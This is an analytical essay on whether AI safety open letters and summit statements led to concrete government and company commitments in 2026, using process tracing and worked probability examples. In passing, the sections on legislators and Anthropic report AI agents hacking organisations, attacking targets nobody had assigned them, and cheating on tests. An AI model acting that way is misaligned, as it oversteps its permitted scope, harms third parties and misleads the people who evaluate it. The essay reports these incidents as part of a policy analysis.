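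In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, the White House science adviser, Kratsios (2026), said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and dismissed climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the American signature as a possible sign that Washington will accept voluntary cooperation but oppose binding rules. That distinction explains American conduct at the two summits better than the number of subjects does, though not completely. By the Indian summit, the administration had also finished the action plan that the anonymous official had been waiting for in Paris, and the hosts had left out the vocabulary it most disliked.

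### Breadth and depth

The text with the most signatories demands the least, as political scientists would expect. They call an agreement deep if it makes governments do much that they would not otherwise do, and broad if it has many members. They usually hold that negotiators must trade depth for breadth, because each additional government may insist on weaker terms. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that governments keen to cooperate can do better by starting as a small group and admitting others later.

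Suppose three governments negotiate over the share of large AI training runs that inspectors may examine. The first would accept up to 80 percent, the second 60 and the third 20. If everyone has to follow the same rule and anyone can refuse, the first two can agree on 60 percent, but including the third lowers the share to 20.

In 2004 Michael Gilligan showed that this trade-off depends on assuming that all members adopt the same policy. If each government can promise a different level, the third can join at 20 without the first two lowering their 80 and 60.

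Gilligan's argument applies well to AI policies such as auditing, incident reporting and spending on safety research, because governments can accept different amounts of each within one agreement. It applies less well to prohibitions, because a developer can move to a country that has not banned, for example, AI systems that copy themselves. The Red Lines organisers give this danger as a reason for common rules. Countries can still adopt a ban at different speeds. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply with its limits.

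In this debate, breadth means the number of members in an agreement, so neither side has shown that listing more harms makes an agreement weaker. Extra subjects can help negotiators reach a deal. A country with no frontier AI companies may care little about thresholds for them, but might accept safety rules in return for computing power or training. The Seoul ministers put safety and inclusion in the same text. But each added subject may also give some government a reason to refuse, as the environmental passages in Paris reportedly did.

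### The Red Lines deadline arrives

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, a harder task than any of the summits had set. As of early December, governments had not announced one.

The organisers had suggested a route with several stages. For the first dated stage, they hoped states would endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February, building on the thresholds that companies had promised in Seoul. The campaign held a meeting during the summit, but this stage failed because the summit's declaration offered only voluntary initiatives.

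The next opportunity was the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum open to all member states, which met in Geneva in July. The campaign's organisers wanted it to produce a document with clear and verifiable red lines. UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* mentions red lines, along with safety, capacity and transparency, as a basis on which member states could set priorities. That puts red lines on the agenda without deciding which systems or uses to prohibit. The General Assembly had also limited the Dialogue to non-military matters, which ruled out two of the campaign's ten examples, autonomous weapons and AI control of nuclear launches.

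The US government opposed the Dialogue before it had met. In the New Delhi speech, Kratsios accused the Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". The US was more willing to deal directly with China, and Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in 2026, but an understanding between two governments would not be the agreement that the signatories requested.

Specialised bodies have done more detailed work. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons used a March 2026 report to start a list of ways people could misuse AI in its field, and a UNESCO group of academics and campaigners is refining possible red lines. France, which holds the G7 presidency until 31 December, named AI safety as a priority. None of this counts as uptake of the call without a document that refers to it.

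In the last stage of their plan, the organisers hoped that by the end of 2026 there would be either a General Assembly resolution that welcomed red lines and invited negotiations, or a ministerial statement that launched negotiations on a treaty. Either would have been a real achievement, but the signed text was more ambitious and demanded that red lines already be in operation by then, with enforcement. A drafter who sets a deadline should check that the campaign's best case would meet it.

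It is hard to blame the long list of harms for this. Governments that opposed global rules did so regardless of what the rules covered, and the United States would still have refused a call that named only loss of control. The list may have made it easier for states to discuss the subject without choosing, but the organisers had deliberately left that choice open.

### How the EU chose its systemic risks

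European officials did have to choose which risks to list. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice explaining how. The code is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses has to show this another way.

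The drafters had a long list of risks in the Act to start from. The Act's introductory recitals, which explain the law without imposing duties, mention weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying models, discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy. One passage repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" exactly, which shows that officials can carry wording from a non-binding summit text into a binding law.

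The code's first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

Discrimination was still on the mandatory list in the second draft, in December. In the third, published in March 2025, the drafters kept only cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They moved discrimination to a separate list of risks that companies could consider, which also included privacy, damage to democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. They also removed automated AI research as a separate risk, but the final code still lists it as a capability that can lead to other risks.

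Rights groups argued that the drafters were rewriting the law. The Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly includes harm to fundamental rights, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office objected to making assessment of such harm optional. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process because the code did not protect access to reliable information. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, later signed the Red Lines call, which does list disinformation. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, joined other legislators in telling the Commission that the change was "dangerous, undemocratic" and created legal uncertainty.

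The best argument for the shorter list is that the same definition requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants, and the Act has separate rules for AI used in hiring. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon probably has to be very capable. But this test does not separate the two lists neatly, because fairly modest models can also produce manipulative propaganda, and manipulation stayed on the list.

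Companies complained more about duties than about which harms were on the list. Meta refused to sign the final code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. The list was not the main objection for Elon Musk's xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, where the list appears, and rejected the copyright chapter.

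The final code, from July 2025, is a partial compromise. Companies must always assess the four named risks. They must also list other possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic for their model. Companies must therefore now consider discrimination, but if a company concludes that it is not a systemic risk for its model, the code does not require testing for it.

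Few risks made the list because each one creates a lot of work for companies, which must run evaluations, define unacceptable risk levels, adopt safeguards and report to the EU's AI Office. By contrast, adding loss of control to the California and New York laws gave companies little extra work, and adding another harm to an open letter takes only a few words. Groups that sign a long list together may therefore compete for places once officials require companies to act on each item. In Brussels, groups that care about discrimination lost more than those that fear loss of control.

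The code's four mandatory risks match four of the six areas that later came up at every Red Lines workshop. The other two, autonomous weapons and children's safety, are not listed as separate mandatory risks. The Red Lines call did not cause the match, since it appeared two months after the code. Signatories to the code must decide when a risk is unacceptable and hold a model back until they have reduced it, but they propose the limit themselves, so the code is not a set of red lines. The AI Office can challenge their judgment, and the Act allows the Commission to fine providers from August 2026.

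## Testing whether a statement caused a commitment

A government can do what a statement demanded without being influenced by it. The Red Lines call can't have influenced the EU's code of practice, because the code came first. Usually the statement comes first, and then the dates alone can't show whether the statement or something else led to the commitment.

| Rival explanation | Example | Evidence that would support it |
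|---|---|---|
| A shocking event | Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials shortly before Illinois passed its audit bill | Officials give the event as their reason, and others who never mention the statement act at the same time |
| Prior plans | The European Commission proposed the AI Act two years before the Pause letter | Drafts or promises from before the statement |
| Lobbying | ControlAI briefed the British lawmakers who signed its text | Records of meetings, or wording that appears in a lobbyist's memo but not in the statement |
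| An election | The United States and Britain changed governments between the Seoul and Paris summits | A stalled measure moves once the majority changes |
| A demand already close to adoption | The United States and China had agreed in principle to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions | Officials were working on the measure when the organisers chose it |

A commitment can have several causes, and a public statement can be one of them. For example, an incident may frighten employees into signing a statement, and a lawmaker may then cite their signatures to get a hearing. A researcher therefore has to ask whether the government would have made the same commitment at the same time if nobody had published the statement. A statement also made a difference if it brought a law forward by a year or led lawmakers to add an audit to it, so it helps to specify beforehand which kind of difference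 to look for.

### Why famous letters are a poor sample

Letters that nobody reported or acted on rarely become well known, so researchers who start from famous letters will miss most of the failures. Suppose organisers publish 60 broad statements and 20 narrow ones, and six of each lead to a law. The success rate is 10 percent for broad statements and 30 percent for narrow ones, but someone who looks only at the 12 successes sees six of each and may conclude that breadth makes no difference.

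Studying only famous letters can also distort the apparent effect of signatories. Suppose a letter becomes famous only if celebrities sign it or if it leads to a law. Every famous letter without celebrities will then have led to a law, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that celebrities make a letter less effective.

### How process tracing works

Process tracing tests a causal claim within a single case. The researcher works out which traces to expect if the claim is true and which to expect under each rival explanation, then looks for all of them. A trace is useful only if one explanation predicts it better than another.

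The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described several kinds of test in 1997. An explanation that fails a hoop test is ruled out, but passing one proves little. Timing is an example, since officials cannot have acted on a statement they had no chance to read. A smoking gun is evidence that would almost never exist unless the explanation were true, such as an email in which a senator's aide tells a colleague to copy a clause from the letter. Finding that email would nearly settle the matter, but its absence would be weak evidence against the explanation because aides seldom write such things down.

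Most traces of a statement's influence are not conclusive, but probabilities help to judge how much they should change one's mind. Suppose a bill passes six months after a statement, and a researcher initially sees a 20 percent chance that the statement mattered. The researcher searches the bill for a distinctive phrase from the statement. If the statement mattered, the phrase would appear 60 percent of the time. If not, it would still appear 10 percent of the time, perhaps because both texts took it from the same expert report. Finding the phrase should therefore raise the researcher's estimate from 20 to 60 percent.

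In 100 such cases, the statement would matter in 20, and 12 of those bills would contain the phrase. It would make no difference in the other 80, and 8 of those bills would contain the phrase anyway. So 20 bills contain the phrase, and the statement mattered for 12 of them, or 60 percent:

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.6

If a bill lacks the phrase, the chance that the statement mattered falls to 10 percent, because it mattered for only 8 of the 80 such bills.

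The next table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Chance that the statement mattered |
|---|---|
| None: the researcher finds the phrase | 60% |
| The phrase was already common and would appear 40% of the time anyway | 27% |
| The researcher starts from a 5% chance instead of 20% | 24% |
| The researcher finds the phrase in the sponsor's press release too, and wrongly treats it as independent evidence | 90% |
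| The researcher also finds a draft of the bill from before the statement, which is five times as likely to exist if the statement did not matter | 23% |

The press release adds almost no evidence, since the sponsor's staff probably copied the phrase from the bill. It is easy to count such copies separately by mistake with AI statements, because a single phrase may appear in a bill, a speech, a press release and twenty news reports.

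These percentages are invented, and in a real case researchers have to estimate them. They should do so before reading the bill, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that the theory predicted whatever they found.

### Pacing the Frontier, event by event

The table shows grades for what happened after *Pacing the Frontier*, in which the employees asked for US support in building tools to slow AI development. A company's support counts only if the company makes a commitment that outsiders can check.

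| Date in 2026 | Event | Level of uptake | What explains it as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a security incident | Came before the statement | |
| 28 July | Employees publish the statement | | |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse it | None | Prior plans |
| 4 August | Representative Josh Gottheimer supports it | Quotation | The incident |
| 3 September | Five state legislators call for a jointly agreed pacing framework | Borrowed wording | The incident, prior plans |
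| Mid-September | Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators | Commitment in force by November, but to something the statement did not request | The incident, faster AI progress |
| September | The United States and China agree on an AI dialogue and an incident hotline | At most a partial match without a trace | The incident, existing diplomacy |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | None | The incident, Anthropic's promise |
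| 30 November | OpenAI proposes limits on AI capability | None | Prior plans, the election |
| 4 December | Anthropic replies | None | OpenAI's proposal |

The Hugging Face incident is a recurring rival explanation. OpenAI disclosed it only a week before the statement, along with a second break-in at a company called Modal Labs, as Axios reported. Anyone who became more worried about AI that summer could have been reacting to the incident, the statement or both.

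The company endorsements are weak evidence that the statement persuaded anyone, because both companies had taken much the same position in June. According to Axios, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June. The following week, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development "when needed", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported. In its endorsement, which Zvi reprinted, Anthropic cited its own June research as a reason for such tools. OpenAI also helped to word the statement, so the influence may have run mainly from the companies to the statement.

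The signatures fit this explanation too. Anthropic, which had been first to call for a way to pause, had the largest share of staff sign. In a rough count by Andrew Trask that Zvi also reprinted, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind.

### A training pause that may have come too early

OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training that summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, attributed these steps partly to the July statement and the growing concern behind it. If Nolan is right, the statement contributed to action far more concrete than its signatories had requested.

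At least one of OpenAI's pauses probably fails the hoop test of timing, meaning it began too early for the statement to have caused it. The day after the statement appeared, Zvi cited a podcast in which Altman said OpenAI had partly stopped work to deal with the problem. According to Axios, Altman also said the incident had forced the company to pause. The statement could still have made later pauses longer or easier to defend to investors. Dated internal messages would help show whether it did, but the companies have little reason to publish them.

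### Gottheimer and the five senators

*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, is the clearest sign that the statement reached Congress. Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, named and supported the letter and repeated its request almost word for word, which places it at the second level. But he first described how OpenAI and Anthropic models had hacked real organisations, and said these incidents showed the need for "clear, mandatory rules of the road".

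Five Democratic senators wrote to the Trump administration on the same day, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Mark Warner's office. They called OpenAI's incident a "dramatic example" of the risks and wanted Congress to create a legal framework for judging which models are dangerous, but did not mention the employees' statement. The incident was therefore enough to make some lawmakers demand rules without the statement. However, the senators had other grievances, mainly the administration's abrupt restrictions on new models in June, so their letter was not a reaction to the incident alone.

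The comparison suggests that the statement gave Gottheimer something specific to support, but that he would probably have called for AI rules that week anyway. His September bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, fits this reading because it addresses the kind of incident he described in August. The bill does not provide for international tools to pace development, so the statement does not reach the fourth level.

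### Where the state legislators' wording came from

Five legislators, the lead sponsors of the frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California, wrote the September letter that the New York State Assembly published. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote that coordinated initiatives "to pace the frontier of AI development" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The statement's request contains nearly the same phrase, with the word "automated" added.

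With the numbers from the worked example, finding this phrase would raise the chance that the statement mattered from 20 to 60 percent. But the example assumed that the phrase would rarely appear if the statement had not mattered. Nolan's summary of Anthropic's June research was that the world lacked tools to "deliberately pace" the acceleration of AI. If that wording was Anthropic's own, the legislators could have picked it up in June, and the chance would be closer to 27 percent. A few minutes' search of the June publications would show whether the wording was Anthropic's.

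Borrowed wording is good evidence that someone knew of a statement, but weaker evidence that they acted because of it. Bores and the other four legislators might have written their letter anyway and only taken its vocabulary from the statement. The letter opened with reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies, and all five had been working on AI safety bills long before July.

The change of addressee suggests that the wider debate around the statement had some influence. The legislators addressed their request to the labs, which responds to the criticism that the companies could start by themselves. This would be a strange coincidence if the legislators had paid no attention to the July debate.

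### How one company's promise spread

Anthropic made the firmest commitment of the autumn. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised that the company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same kind of access as employees, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. These evaluators had begun work by November. Outsiders can check at least that the work has started, so this is a company commitment in force.

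Amodei's commitment has a visible but weak link to the July statement. He took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from it and linked to its website. But he said he changed his mind because AI was increasingly building its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He had also signed the statement himself, so it can hardly have introduced him to the idea. Still, people are not always right about their own motives, and an executive may prefer to cite facts rather than a petition by his own staff. Karpf's complaint about Anthropic's coming share sale also suggests a commercial motive, since a reputation for caution may appeal to some investors.

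The evidence for what happened next is much stronger. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that within days of Amodei's essay, Altman called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and added that "we will do the same". Altman was explicitly answering Amodei and used the same wording. Together with the timing, this is close to conclusive evidence that one chief executive's essay produced a promise from a rival company. There is no equally clear evidence of a reaction to the employees' statement.

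Two weeks later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page pact provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and that President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei's essay included evaluators and the July statement did not, so the essay is the more likely source, if either text was a source at all. The accord also fits what the administration wanted anyway. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

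### The United States and China

The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a hotline for reporting incidents. Amodei (2026) applauded the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The agreement is the event that looks most like the international effort the employees had requested, and an official could cite it to claim that the government had met their request.

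The content of the agreement suggests that the break-in, rather than the statement, led to it. Governments responding to the statement would presumably have discussed how to measure or slow AI progress, while governments worried by the break-in would want to warn each other about similar incidents. A hotline lets them give those warnings but doesn't measure or slow progress. China had also rejected the idea of slowing down that month, when a foreign ministry spokesman accused American companies of "fearmongering", as White reported. The two presidents were meeting anyway, and summits tend to produce announcements of this kind.

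Lobbying could also explain American interest in the subject. The day after the statement appeared, Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios. If the government later funds pacing tools, a researcher will have to separate the effect of the statement from that of his private conversations.

The request was also close to existing policy. The employees wrote that the effort should build on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", and an executive order already provided for voluntary government review of new models before release. If officials extend that review, they may only be following plans they made before July.

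### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, quotes the proposal's two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

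A shared measure is the sort of technical tool the employees had in mind. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki had proposed perplexity as a common measure a week earlier. Pachocki had also co-written OpenAI's call for coordinated slowing in June and signed the statement in July. The simplest explanation is that he has favoured such limits since at least June and has been working out the details.

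The Democrats' victory in November may also have contributed, because a company that expects new rules has a reason to propose its own first. The victory came too late to explain OpenAI's position in June, but it could explain why the company published a more detailed proposal when it did. It would not explain the timing if OpenAI had scheduled publication before the vote.

Downes thought the proposal was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little harsh, but the two principles contain no number or date, and a company can change "evolving" limits and still comply with them. A coder should record that a company made a proposal but no commitment.

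Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and also a signatory, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it. The title repeats words from the statement, but the proposal four days earlier was the obvious cause of the reply.

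This exchange is closer to the joint framework that the state legislators wanted than to what the employees requested. Two labs are now publicly discussing a measure, but they have not agreed on a limit or on who would verify it. There is no evidence that either company was responding to the legislators.

### Narrow wording or powerful signatories

*Pacing the Frontier* named one danger and made one request. Within six weeks, two leading AI companies had endorsed it, it had gained a supporter in Congress, and the lawmakers who wrote three state laws had echoed it. That is a good record for an open letter, but it is little evidence that the narrow wording helped. Lawmakers might have paid as much attention to such senior signatories if the letter had also mentioned jobs and children.

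It makes more sense to match statements by whom the organisers approached than by how powerful the signatories were, and to treat the signatures as part of the outcome, because wording affects who signs. If a narrow text attracts a chief scientist who would have refused a broad one, and the chief scientist attracts a congressman, the wording contributed to the result. Comparing only statements with equally powerful signatories would hide this effect.

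According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed the statement without knowing what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Both were hesitant and seem to have signed because the request was modest. Their comments don't suggest that leaving out other harms persuaded them.

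### A better study

A better study would begin with a list of statements instead of a list of successes. Researchers could collect every public statement on AI from a fixed period that had a recognisable demand and, say, at least 20 signatories. They could start with the Future of Life Institute's list of its own letters. Forgotten letters are harder to find, so researchers would need to search news archives, petition sites and the websites of unions, churches and professional societies.

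They would then pair broad statements with otherwise similar narrow ones. Choosing statements published in the same month helps, because both appear amid the same news, but it is not enough. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a letter in support of open AI models that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted on 24 July, four days before the employees' statement. Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed it, so both texts had powerful backers and appeared just after the same incident. But an administration that dislikes regulation would find it much easier to support open models than to help slow AI down. Paired statements therefore also need similar demands, similar addressees, and organisers with similar budgets and contacts.

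Researchers have to code each new statement before anyone knows its outcome. In the week it appears, two people would record its harms and demands and choose the phrases to search for later. They would also write down which traces they expect if the statement matters, and how likely each trace would be if it doesn't. A year later, different people would grade the statement's uptake. The researchers could give these graders the demand and the search phrases but not the list of harms, so that they don't favour one kind of statement.

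Statements rarely lead to commitments, so such a study needs a large sample. If 10 percent of broad statements and 30 percent of narrow ones led to a bill, researchers would need about 60 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the true figures were 10 and 15 percent, they would need nearly 700 of each, which is probably more than anyone has published. Researchers could use fewer statements if they counted mentions and quotations, but then they would be measuring attention instead of commitments.

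Organisers could learn more quickly from an experiment. They would write two versions of one letter, with the same demand and signatories but different lists of harms, and send each version to a random half of the legislators they want to reach. They would compare how many offices reply, agree to a meeting or support a bill. Signatories would have to approve both versions, and some offices might notice the difference if they compared copies. The experiment would still provide the first direct evidence of how the choice of harms affects legislators when the signatories stay the same.
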